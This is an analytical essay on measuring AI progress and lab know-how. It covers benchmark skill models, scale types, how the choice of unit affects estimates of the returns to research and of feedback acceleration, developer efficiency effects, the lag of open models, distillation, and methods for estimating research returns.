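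$$g_b + \frac{1-g_b}{1+e^{-(a_{b1}x_{m1} + a_{b2}x_{m2} + a_{b3}x_{m3} + a_{b4}x_{m4} - d_b)}}$$

where g_b is the score from guessing, the x's are model m's four skills, the a's state how much each skill counts on benchmark b, and d_b is the benchmark's difficulty. A strong skill can make up for a weak one. The fit groups the benchmarks into abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and older question-answering tests.

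The four skills predict scores left out of the fit much better than one index does, but there is hardly enough data to estimate them. Only about 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and repeated fits at first produced different sets of skills. To get consistent skills, the researchers had to assume that better-qualified people are at least as good at everything as less-qualified people, and that a new model probably improves on its predecessor in the same family. The second assumption is sensible, but it builds some progress into the measurements that forecasters would use to estimate progress. The ECI, by contrast, doesn't use release dates. The newest models also haven't taken the older question-answering tests, so estimates of their skill at question answering come mostly from the assumptions.

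### Testing models on Epoch AI's own work

Testing more skills doesn't help if all the tests differ from the work people want models to do. In February 2026, Anson Ho tried to automate his job at Epoch AI, and the AI agents failed all of his tasks. Epoch AI then turned the idea into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks from the organisation's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant context and use the right tools, and Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

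*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each averaging 65 percent of the points on the grading rubric. An article that meets two thirds of the requirements may still be unpublishable, so this result is less useful than it sounds. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others. None met the employee standard, including the two with the highest ECI.

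Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, they usually calibrate difficulty against earlier AI models rather than people, and labs sometimes train for the tests. If labs are learning to improve easy-to-grade skills faster than other skills, a rising ECI overstates how quickly their general know-how is growing.

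The evidence for such a gap comes from one research organisation, which used a small set of tasks and its own graders. A pass mark also hides progress below it, since a model that rises from 30 to 65 percent still fails. The test does avoid one weakness of most benchmarks, because the model has to work out what the question is as well as answer it.

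## Whether knowledge can be measured on a cardinal scale

A model whose score rises from 30 to 65 percent has clearly improved, but its developer doesn't necessarily know twice as much. Forecasters need to measure how much know-how has grown, because the idea production function relates each year's addition to know-how to the amount a lab already has, and the returns to research, r, compare percentage growth in know-how with percentage growth in effort. Percentage growth in know-how makes sense only on a cardinal scale, where the size of differences or ratios has meaning, as well as the order of the values.

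### Types of scale

Psychologists faced this problem before AI forecasters did. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness, without agreeing. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, and sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without becoming less useful.

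On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which, and any other rising series of numbers would record the same order. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals a rise from 20 to 30, but 60 degrees isn't twice as hot as 30, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86. Length, mass and duration have ratio scales, with a true zero. Switching from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same constant, so a plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

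Stevens offers a quick test. If the numbers still serve their purpose after you square or cube them all, the scale isn't even an interval scale.

The type of scale can depend on how something is measured. The scratch test can only rank minerals by hardness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mention later tests, such as those of Brinell and Vickers, that allow ratio scales. So the lack of a good scale for know-how today doesn't prove that none is possible.

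| Measure | Scale of the numbers themselves | As a measure of know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending, adjusted for prices | Ratio | Records what research cost, which may differ greatly from what the lab learned |
| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Ratio, since doubling A halves the operations needed | Ratio only if "twice the know-how" means "half the compute" |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Interval, if one accepts the model behind it | Interval at best |
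| METR's time horizon | Ratio, since it is a length of time | Perhaps only order, since a four-hour task needn't take twice the know-how of a two-hour one |

The ECI's equal steps come from an assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. Scores are noisy, so a somewhat different curve might fit about as well and give different spacing between models.

The same progress can look linear on one of these scales and exponential on another. If each doubling of the time horizon still corresponds to roughly 5 ECI points, a steady gain of 14 points a year is equivalent to a sevenfold rise in the time horizon every year.

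Percentage growth in the ECI is meaningless because the index's zero is arbitrary. A rise from 160 to 174 is about 9 percent, but if Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the same rise would be 23 percent. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by defining capability as e^ECI. Adding a constant to every ECI score then multiplies capability by a constant, which does not affect elasticities. But the size of a point is still arbitrary. If Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 170 instead of 150 and kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, every gap between models would have doubled, and the new capability measure would be the square of the old one, apart from a constant factor.

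### How the unit changes the returns to research

A has the same ambiguity if it is supposed to represent an amount of knowledge. Take any positive number k and define a new measure, B = A^k. It puts labs and years in exactly the same order as A does. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = k A^{k-1}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\theta R^{\lambda} A^{k-\beta} = k\theta R^{\lambda} B^{1-\beta/k}$$

This is the idea production function again, with kθ in place of θ and β/k in place of β. The exponent on research effort, λ, hasn't changed. The returns to research measured in B are therefore

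$$r_B = \frac{\lambda}{\beta/k} = k\,r$$

Measuring knowledge as A or as A² fits any data equally well, so regressions can't be used to choose between the two. If one economist uses A and finds r = 0.8, another who uses A² will find r = 1.6 from the same data.

A forecaster could measure know-how by how much smaller a model can be at the same performance, which seems about as reasonable as measuring it by how much less compute the model needs. Under the Chinchilla rule, labs increase model size and training data together, and training compute is roughly proportional to their product, so a fourfold reduction in compute corresponds to a twofold reduction in size. Know-how measured by size is therefore A^(1/2), and r is half as large.

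The number of papers is a more extreme case. Each time it doubles, A doubles about thirteen times, so r estimated from the number of papers is about a thirteenth of r estimated from A.

The statement that r is above 1 therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the unit. The weaker claim that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't depend on the unit, because it requires only that β is above zero, and β/k is above zero whenever β is. But whether β is above 1 depends on k.

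### What survives a change of unit

The threshold of r = 1 for self-sustaining acceleration assumes a particular unit too. In the model behind it, AI systems do the research, so research effort rises with A. Suppose a one percent rise in A raises research effort by φ percent, with all outside inputs fixed. Then R is proportional to A^φ, and substituting this into the idea production function gives

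$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda\varphi - \beta}$$

Growth speeds up by itself if λφ is greater than β, or equivalently if rφ, the strength of the whole feedback loop, is greater than 1.

In terms of B, research effort is proportional to B^(φ/k). Changing the unit multiplies r by k and divides φ by k, so their product stays the same. Here is an example with invented values:

| Measure of know-how | Returns to research | Response of research effort to know-how | Strength of the loop |
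|---|---|---|---|
| A^(1/2) | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| A | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| A² | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

All three rows predict acceleration, although r is below 1 in the first. The rule that r must exceed 1 works only if know-how is measured in a unit where doubling it doubles research effort. Compute may be such a unit. If better methods let a lab run equally good AI researchers on half the chips, it can run twice as many of them. But A measures savings in training, and a method that reduces the compute needed to train a model doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it.

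Cunningham and colleagues point out the same invariance for their capability measure. They estimate that capability rises by about 6.5 percent for each one percent rise in A. With r = 1, acceleration then requires research effort to rise by about 15 percent per ECI point. If GPT-5's score were set at 170 instead of 150, the 6.5 percent would become 13 percent, and the required rise in effort would fall to about 7.7 percent per point. Two new points equal one old point, so the requirement is unchanged.

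Taking logarithms is a bigger change. If A rises tenfold every year, from 10 to 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, its base-ten logarithm rises from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. A grows by 900 percent every year, but its logarithm grows by 100 percent, then 50 percent, then 33 percent. Someone who treated the logarithm as the amount of knowledge would conclude that ideas were getting harder to find, even if a fixed staff raised A by the same percentage every year.

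Acceleration can disappear in the same way. If A's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to log A, that rate keeps rising forever, while log A grows at a constant percentage rate. So whether a forecast shows "accelerating progress" can depend on the scale, even though the predicted events are the same.

A forecast that knowledge becomes infinite by a certain date holds whether knowledge is measured by A or by its logarithm. Suppose A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A², with time in years. It reaches 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and 1,000 after 0.999 years, and grows without limit as the end of the year approaches. Its base-ten logarithm reaches 1, 2 and 3 at the same times and also grows without limit. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate by that date.

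### When the scale distorts the estimates

The exponent k cancels out of rφ only because the equations consist of powers multiplied together. *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models* (Freyberger, 2020) examines this problem in models of how children develop skills. In these models, a child's later skill depends on present skill and on what the parents invest, much as a lab's know-how depends on past know-how and research effort. Nobody can observe skill directly, so economists infer it from measures such as test scores and fix its scale by convention, for example by setting the coefficient that links skill to one of the tests to 1.

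If the production function is Cobb-Douglas, meaning that it multiplies powers of its inputs, the convention doesn't conflict with the data, but it affects the estimated parameters and some predictions. If the function has a constant elasticity of substitution, the form that Whitfill and Wu fitted to compute and labour, the convention becomes an extra assumption that the data may contradict, and imposing it biases the estimates. Freyberger warns that recording a skill measure in months instead of years can change how long skills seem to last and which investments in children seem best.

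The cause is the same power transformation as before. In models of this type, a test score usually tracks the logarithm of skill, so multiplying the score by twelve raises the implied skill to the twelfth power. A Cobb-Douglas function can offset this by dividing that input's exponent by twelve. The other form uses one exponent for all inputs, so it can't adjust for just one of them.

For AI research, suppose that human effort H and AI capability C combine as

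$$R = \frac{2}{1/H + 1/C}$$

which has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Both inputs start at 1. If C rises to 16 while H stays the same, research effort rises 1.88-fold. If a forecaster measures AI capability by the square root of C, it rises only to 4, and the same formula gives 1.6-fold. These are different predictions about the same AI systems. Whitfill and Wu avoid the problem because they count people and operations, which have ratio scales. It would arise if someone put a benchmark-based measure such as e^ECI into their formula.

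Freyberger also gives a precise test for whether a choice of scale is harmless. The choice is a true normalization with respect to some result if imposing it doesn't change which values of that result are consistent with the data. Using A instead of A² is a true normalization for the strength of the feedback loop but not for r.

### The argument against any single stock

So far the problem has been how to scale a quantity. A more basic objection is that the quantity doesn't exist. The argument has four premises:

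1. Know-how is a collection of unlike things, such as code, data recipes and staff skill.
2. Two labs' collections may overlap without either containing the other.
3. The weights needed to add up the items depend on what the know-how is for.
4. Gains in different items may not multiply together.

If all four are true, a lab has a definite amount of know-how only relative to some purpose, and the growth rate of its knowledge stock partly reflects the choice of accounting method.

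A shop can add up its bread and its bicycles in money, because both have prices. The British economist Joan Robinson doubted that this worked even for machines. She complained that students learn to write output as a function of labour and capital, are told that labour is measured in hours, and then have to move on before they can ask what units capital is measured in. The question matters because a machine's value depends on the profits people expect from it, and profits were among the things economists wanted the theory to explain.

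Measuring a lab's know-how in money is circular. A method that halves training compute saves more money on a bigger run, so the value of the know-how depends on how much the lab will invest later. Forecasters would need to know future investment before they could measure the present stock of know-how.

Defenders of single-stock models reply that separating the different kinds of knowledge would complicate the models without changing their conclusions. That is probably often true, but Cunningham and colleagues describe an exception. They separate the efficiency of training AI models from the efficiency of running them. Progress in each can speed up research on the other, and together they can sustain an acceleration even if neither could alone. If gains in running efficiency then stop helping research on training, running efficiency may accelerate while training efficiency doesn't, a difference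 that a single measure of knowledge would not show.

The two-stock model also shows that forecasters don't always need to add the two stocks together. Raising each stock to its own power, as with A^k, changes both sides of the condition for acceleration by the same factor. Forecasters can therefore use the model to predict whether progress will accelerate without deciding how much training know-how equals a given amount of know-how about running models.

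The premise about overlapping collections matters most for comparing labs. If one lab knows everything another knows and something more, any sensible measure will rank it higher. Likewise, a lab that forgets nothing has at least as much know-how this year as last. But rival labs each have secrets, and the differing strengths of Claude and Gemini models on benchmarks are weak evidence that the labs know different kinds of things. A stock measure is therefore more reliable for tracking one lab over time than for ranking two labs, although high staff turnover would make it less reliable for tracking too.

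The weight given to each piece of knowledge also clearly depends on purpose. Suppose lab X has a method that halves the compute needed for training, and lab Y has one that halves the compute needed to answer users. For a company that uses 80 percent of its compute for training, X's method saves 40 percent of the total and Y's saves 10 percent. For a company with the opposite split, the figures are reversed.

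A covers only part of what labs want from their methods. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, which reduces the time and energy used in training but not the number of operations, so it does not raise A. They also note that some changes that save modest amounts of compute make training much more stable. They suggest tracking progress on several measures, including stability and the cost of deployment.

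Even for one purpose, the weight of a discovery can depend on what the lab already knows. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training run that requires two processes, with total compute equal to the sum of what each uses. If each uses half of the compute, a tenfold improvement in one of them raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold. A second tenfold improvement in the same process raises it by only another 9 percent, because the other process now uses most of the compute.

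The remaining premise is that gains may not compound. One critic of effective-compute forecasts imagines a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next, and ten times as many pears the year after. If the farm started with equal amounts of each, it now grows ten times as much fruit, not 1,000 times as much. Similarly, a strict data filter may help this year's models but be useless for next year's, which need more text than the filter leaves. Multiplying the yearly gains would then count savings that no current model benefits from.

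This is a good reason to distrust long chains of yearly figures, but much progress isn't like the fruit example. Transformers still beat the older architecture at larger scales, and by a wider margin. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the methods from their ablations, the total gain was about two thirds of the sum of the separate gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest was lost because the methods overlapped, not because they went out of date, but both kinds of loss cause the same error in a forecast that multiplies the separate gains together.

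I think the argument rules out a single measure of the knowledge stock that is right for every purpose. It still allows one tied to a particular use, provided that something real determines the weights.

### Compute saved as a unit

The best candidate for a cardinal unit of know-how is the compute it saves. Economists can compare the value of a quieter street with that of a shorter commute by asking how much more rent people would pay for each. Money works as a common unit because people trade it for both. Similarly, labs can often reach the same capability with either better methods or more compute. The rate at which they can substitute one for the other lets us express different kinds of know-how together as a number of operations.

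This choice also settles the exponent. Two runs of 10^24 operations use 2 × 10^24 operations in total, and squaring the counts would break that addition. So a method that halves the compute needed gives a twofold saving, not a fourfold one. Know-how itself needn't add up in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes "derived" measurement, which determines one quantity from others, such as density from mass and volume. Measuring know-how through compute would be similar.

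Willingness to pay for a litre of water depends on how thirsty the buyer is and how much money they have. Compute saved would measure a fixed amount of know-how only if the saving were the same at every capability level and every scale of compute.

The evidence suggests that knowledge can't be measured on a cardinal scale. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* discusses estimates for image recognition in which the time for required compute to halve varied by an order of magnitude, depending on the level of performance chosen. Researchers can fit one rate to all levels, but this requires a lot of good data, which they seldom have, and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

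The same essay separates two questions that people often confuse: how many times more compute old methods would need to match what new methods can do now, and how many times less compute new methods need to match what old methods could do. The answers are equal if the saving is the same at every scale, but they differ on the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to Transformers and the older LSTMs. If an LSTM would need 100 times the compute to match a Transformer trained on some budget, a Transformer could match an LSTM trained on that same budget with only about 28 times less compute. Both figures are correct, and either could be reported as "the" efficiency gain.

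The ECI has a version of this problem. To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues assume that better methods raise capability by the same amount at every level of training compute. They acknowledge that better methods might instead make capability rise faster as compute increases, but leave the question to future work because answering it requires comparing capability gains at very different compute budgets.

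An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the ECI rises by 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which is about what Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies. If new methods add 7 points at every scale, they cut the compute needed to reach any given capability by a factor of about three. Now suppose instead that they leave results at 10^20 operations unchanged but raise the slope from 15 points to 16. Matching what the old methods achieve with 10^24 operations then takes 1.8 times less compute, and matching what the old methods achieve with 10^28 takes 3.2 times less. A forecaster who measured the saving at around 10^24 could not assume that it would be the same at larger scales.

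Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the saving as a function of compute, and any single multiplier is just its value at one point.

### What a local scale allows

Compute saved still has a ratio scale at a single point, or across a range where the function is nearly flat. The width of that range depends on the methods. A single number may work reasonably well for improvements within the Transformer family, whose savings seem to vary little with scale, but a new architecture could change that as much as the Transformer did.

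For example, a lab could report that its current methods need a third of the compute that last year's did to reach a stated score on coding tasks, in runs of around 10^26 operations. Forecasters could do arithmetic with that figure. They could compare it with a rival's gain on the same tasks at the same scale, or divide its growth rate by that of research effort to estimate r for that setting. They could also use the estimate in a feedback calculation, as long as the response of research effort to A used the same definition of A.

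It wouldn't show that the lab knows three times as much as before, or that the gain would be threefold for biology tasks. Comparing this r with one for farming based on crop yields wouldn't be safe either, because nothing establishes how a doubling of yield corresponds to a halving of training compute. The ratio between the two estimates could reflect the units alone.

Labs could check how widely a figure for the compute saved by new methods applies by measuring it at two or more scales and on more than one set of tasks. If last year's methods need three times as much compute as the new ones at both 10^24 and 10^26 operations, it is reasonable to use one number for the scales in between. If the ratio is two at the smaller scale and five at the larger, forecasters have to predict the size of future runs before they can say how much compute the new methods will save.

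## Separating one lab's know-how from shared knowledge

A lab can release a better model because it used more compute, because the whole field had learned better methods, or because it knew something its rivals didn't. Algorithmic efficiency (A) removes the effect of compute but still mixes public knowledge with the lab's secrets.

### Comparing developers

Mertens and colleagues tried to separate these sources statistically. For each of their 809 models they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and an estimate of training compute T based on the model's size and the amount of training data. They fitted this equation:

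$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = b_0 + b\,\log_{10} T + d + v + e$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score y, which is 0 at 50 percent, 1 at 73 percent and 2 at 88 percent. The coefficient b measures the effect of compute. Models released in the same period share d, which stands for what the field had learned by then. Models from the same developer share v, the developer effect. The remainder, e, is specific to each model.

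They estimated b at 0.789, so ten times the compute raises a score of 50 percent to 69 percent. Dividing any other effect by b and raising 10 to the result gives the factor by which that effect reduces the compute needed for the same score. The effect for models released between July 2024 and March 2025 was 0.692 relative to those released before October 2023, which makes the newer models 10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5 times as efficient.

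The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the shared gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the standard estimate of 3-fold. But the estimate is slightly higher for the middle period than for the last one. Progress surely didn't stop in 2024, so the mix of models probably changed. Among the ten main developers alone, the shared gain was only 2.2-fold and statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

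Developer effects use small developers as the baseline. The ranges below follow from the study's standard errors, with b held fixed.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Rough 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 61-fold | 37 to 99 |
| OpenAI | 10-fold | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9-fold | 0.2 to 390 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7-fold | 2.3 to 22 |
| Meta | 5-fold | 1.0 to 23 |
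| DeepSeek | 2.3-fold | 0.6 to 8 |

In this sample, Microsoft and Nvidia have about the same estimate, and both specialised in efficient small models. The data are not enough to establish whether OpenAI and Anthropic were more efficient than small developers.

Models from the same developer also differed greatly. After adjusting for compute, period and developer, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. Some of this difference may also be private know-how, because the equation gives each developer one effect for the whole period, and anything a lab learned during that period ends up in e.

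### Two ways of dividing the credit

When better methods and more compute occur together, their effects overlap. The Shapley decomposition divides the credit by adding the factors in every possible order and averaging each one's contribution.

Suppose compute alone explains 40 percent of the variation in scores, developers alone explain 30 percent, and the two together explain 50 percent. Compute adds 40 points if it enters first and 20 if it enters second, so it gets the average, 30. Developers add 30 points if they enter first and 10 if they enter second, so they get 20. The method splits the overlap equally for fairness, and the split doesn't show what caused the overlap.

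Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation, developers about 18 percent and release period about 3 percent. The remaining 47 percent was specific to individual models.

The finding that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier comes from a separate calculation of only two models. Llama 2 70B had the best score in the first period (30.2 percent), and GPT-4.5 had the best in the last (84.6 percent). Mertens and colleagues added up the terms of the equation for each model and found that compute made up 77 percent of the total for Llama 2 and 88 percent for GPT-4.5.

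Shares like these depend on where the count of compute starts. The study's coefficients reproduce both figures if the count starts at about 10^18 operations. Starting at 10^22 would give about 52 and 81 percent.

The change between the two models doesn't have this problem. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta added 0.3, while model-specific factors subtracted 1.3. By this calculation, compute accounts for more than the entire gain.

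This is compatible with a 61-fold gap between developers because compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold. OpenAI and Meta also differed only about 2-fold in efficiency. Away from the frontier, the compute needed for the main developers' smallest model to reach 15 percent on the test had fallen 50-fold by the end of the sample. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to that reduction.

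### Weak points in the estimate

For large closed models, the study uses compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose figure for GPT-4.5 is about ten times Epoch AI's. With Epoch AI's figure and the same coefficient, compute still accounts for 2.1 of the 2.5 points.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without these estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. They conclude that scaling still dominates, but they seem to have overstated DeepSeek-V3's compute. Their figure is 19 times Epoch AI's, about what one would expect if they had counted every parameter. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, an 18-fold difference.

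According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 used only four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. By the study's own coefficient, that increase explains about 0.5 points of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds. The conclusion about the frontier therefore depends heavily on GPT-4.5, which used an unusually large amount of compute. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, a March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3 scores within a point of GPT-4.5, despite using less than a hundredth of the training compute.

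Errors like this also distort the developer effects, and the 2.3-fold effect for DeepSeek is probably too low. *Sloth* (2024), a method for predicting benchmark scores, has a similar efficiency term for each family of models. That term includes the effects of data quality, post-training and any other hidden factor. The developer effect also includes the effect of the compute that a lab spent on "teacher" models.

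The baseline is questionable too. Most of the sample comes from a public leaderboard, where 770 entries derive from just 211 base models. A small company's fine-tuned version of a Llama model includes Meta's compute and much of Meta's know-how.

The choice of test affects the main result less than it affects the spread among models from the same developer. On a set of hard mathematics problems, compute's share at the frontier was about 75 percent, but that spread rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. The sample ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models, so it can't show whether private methods for training them have since given some labs a larger lead.

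Even perfect data would not fully separate the effects of know-how and compute, because a lab's know-how may attract compute. Suppose a lab's methods are three times as good as a rival's, and investors therefore give it ten times the compute. Its effective compute is then 30 times the rival's, and on a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 68 percent of the advantage. But the lab would not have received the extra compute without its better methods.

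Some evidence suggests that compute is moving this way. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* reports that SpaceXAI sells $26 billion worth of GPUs a year to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own. Separating cause from effect would require labs whose compute changed for reasons unrelated to their methods, such as export controls on chips.

### Lag as a measure

A simpler approach is to measure how long rivals take to catch up. Epoch AI estimated that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model wasn't significantly better. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the estimated lag is six months.

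A lag corresponds to a difference in efficiency equal to how much methods improve in that time. If methods improve 3-fold a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a difference of 3^(4/12), or about 1.4-fold.

| Lag | If methods improve 3-fold a year | If methods improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 8 months | 2.1-fold | 4.6-fold |

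The eight-month row allows for models trained to do well on public benchmarks. The gap in *How far behind are open models* was almost twice as large on private benchmarks. Closed labs also keep some of their best models unreleased. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe the two months before late August as a breakout period for open models, so the gap may have narrowed since Epoch AI measured it.

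The conversion works only if both sides have the same compute, which they don't. Suppose the leader's compute and the efficiency of its methods each triple every year, so its effective compute grows 2.1-fold in four months. A follower that trails by four months with a tenth of the compute must get 4.8 times as much out of each operation as the leader. A short lag can therefore mean that the follower uses its compute more efficiently than the leader does, although it may owe some of that efficiency to the leader.

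### How know-how spreads

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how labs with little compute benefit from the discoveries of labs with more. Discoveries spread when researchers read papers, talk to each other and change jobs, and researchers can also reconstruct a method from very little information. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed with their own within months. Much of the benefit may come from knowing that something is possible.

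Copying still takes time. If a final training run lasts three months, a follower that learned every secret on the day of a release would be three months behind. A follower that was four months behind would therefore have spent only about one month working out what the leader did.

Hiring can move know-how that nobody has written down, but it doesn't mainly help the labs that are behind. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs, and Epoch AI thinks that the labs with the most compute probably have the best staff. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but others move from universities and smaller labs to the leading labs.

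Distillation favours followers more clearly, since they can train on the outputs of a model that a richer lab paid to develop. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It works less well for very small models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics competition, while a version distilled into a 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 percent and one distilled into a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9 percent.

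A follower that distils a leader's model gets the results of the leader's know-how without learning how to produce them. It would still need its own environments and infrastructure for training by trial and error, and it would fall behind if the leader stopped releasing its best models. The lag in benchmark scores therefore understates the lag in know-how when followers rely on distillation.

### Meta between Llama 4 and Muse Spark

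Meta seems to offer a natural test of what hiring can do. It had plenty of compute, fell behind with Llama 4, went on a hiring spree for its new superintelligence group and returned a year later with a much stronger model. Epoch AI's index shows the change:

| Meta model | Release | ECI | Best model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 145.1 |
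| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 |

OpenAI had passed Maverick's score almost seven months before Maverick came out. Muse Spark was only about two months behind by the same measure. In one year, Meta made the progress that had taken the frontier about 17 months. Over 17 months, methods improve 4.7-fold if they improve 3-fold a year, and 26-fold if they improve 10-fold a year. Meta's claimed saving in pretraining compute, more than tenfold, is between these two figures, so the company may simply have caught up with what other leading labs already knew.

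Meta may not have lacked know-how. Maverick used a seventeenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B and scored four points higher. It also matched the original DeepSeek-V3 with a third less compute. Meta was doing well by the usual measure of algorithmic efficiency just as it fell behind. Distillation may be part of the explanation, since Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one, whose compute these figures leave out. Meta also released no Llama 4 model trained with nearly as much compute as its earlier flagship.

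Still, the case is decent evidence that a rich lab can close most of a large gap within a year, and that rivals' private know-how didn't prevent it. We can't tell from it how much of the recovery came from the people Meta hired, because over the same year Meta also rebuilt its training system, adopted reasoning methods that were no longer secret and worked with over 1,000 physicians on health data. *Life After Llama* lists Muse Spark's size, architecture and training data as undisclosed, and outsiders can't calculate the model's efficiency without knowing its training compute. They also can't observe what Meta would have achieved with the same chips and its old staff.

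## Estimating the returns to research effort

Published estimates of r, the returns to research, range from about 0.25 for the American economy to about 4 for some kinds of software. Some of that spread reflects real differences in how hard fields are to improve, and some comes from the choice of unit for know-how. The data are also limited, and the methods for estimating r differ mainly in how much data they need.

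### Dividing growth rates

The quick estimate, g_A divided by g_R, needs only one growth rate for progress and one for effort. To see when it works, take the logarithm of the growth equation, g_A = θR^λA^(−β), and differentiate with respect to time:

$$\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A$$

The left side is the rate at which A's growth is itself speeding up or slowing down. Call it h. Dividing by βg_R and rearranging gives

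$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} = r - \frac{h}{\beta g_R}$$

The ratio equals r only if h is zero, meaning that A grows at a steady rate. It overestimates r if progress is slowing (h is negative) and underestimates r if progress is speeding up.

Suppose a lab triples its effort every year and λ and β are both 0.5, so that r is 1. The field is young and full of easy ideas, and A is growing tenfold a year. The ratio is 2.1, about twice the true value of r. A year later, A's growth has slowed to 4.8-fold a year and the ratio is 1.4. After three years, A is growing 3.4-fold a year and the ratio is 1.1.

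The error shrinks as A's doubling time approaches its steady-state value. The gap between the two halves every ln 2/(λg_R) years, which is about 15 months in this example, and closes more slowly if effort grows slowly or λ is small. Erdil and colleagues therefore recommend the ratio only for rough calculations and warn that it can mislead when λ is small.

With A measured at three dates instead of two, a forecaster who is willing to assume a value for λ can drop the assumption of steady growth. At λ = 1, each unit of effort adds the same amount to A^β, so

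$$\frac{A_2^{\beta} - A_0^{\beta}}{A_1^{\beta} - A_0^{\beta}} = \frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

where C₁ and C₂ are the total effort from the first date to the second and third dates. If A triples between the first two dates and triples again by the third, the left side simplifies to 3^β + 1. A lab that has put in four times as much total effort by the third date as by the second then has β = 1 and r = 1. If total effort has risen only 2.73-fold, β is 0.5 and r is 2. The weakness is that one bad measurement of A can change the answer completely.

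### Regression and maximum likelihood

The growth equation has three unknowns, θ, λ and β, so estimating all of them requires growth rates for at least three periods, plus a fourth to allow for random noise. With a longer series, a forecaster can fit a linear regression:

$$\ln g_A = \ln\theta - \beta \ln A + \lambda \ln R$$

Each observation covers an interval short enough that effort barely changes. The regression fails if A ever stops growing or falls, because zero and negative growth have no logarithm. For example, American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues couldn't use this method on it.

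A more common problem is that A and R rise together. If their logarithms have correlation ρ, n observations provide only about as much information about λ and β separately as n(1 − ρ²) observations of uncorrelated series would. When both grow at constant rates, ρ is 1, and the regression can still recover r but can't distinguish a field with λ = β = 1 from one with λ = β = 0.2.

Maximum likelihood estimation adds random shocks to the growth equation and searches for the parameter values that make the observed history most probable. It can handle years in which A fell or jumped suddenly, but the forecaster has to specify how the shocks behave. For example, they can be independent for each unit of research or shared by all research done at the same moment. Erdil and colleagues report that this choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

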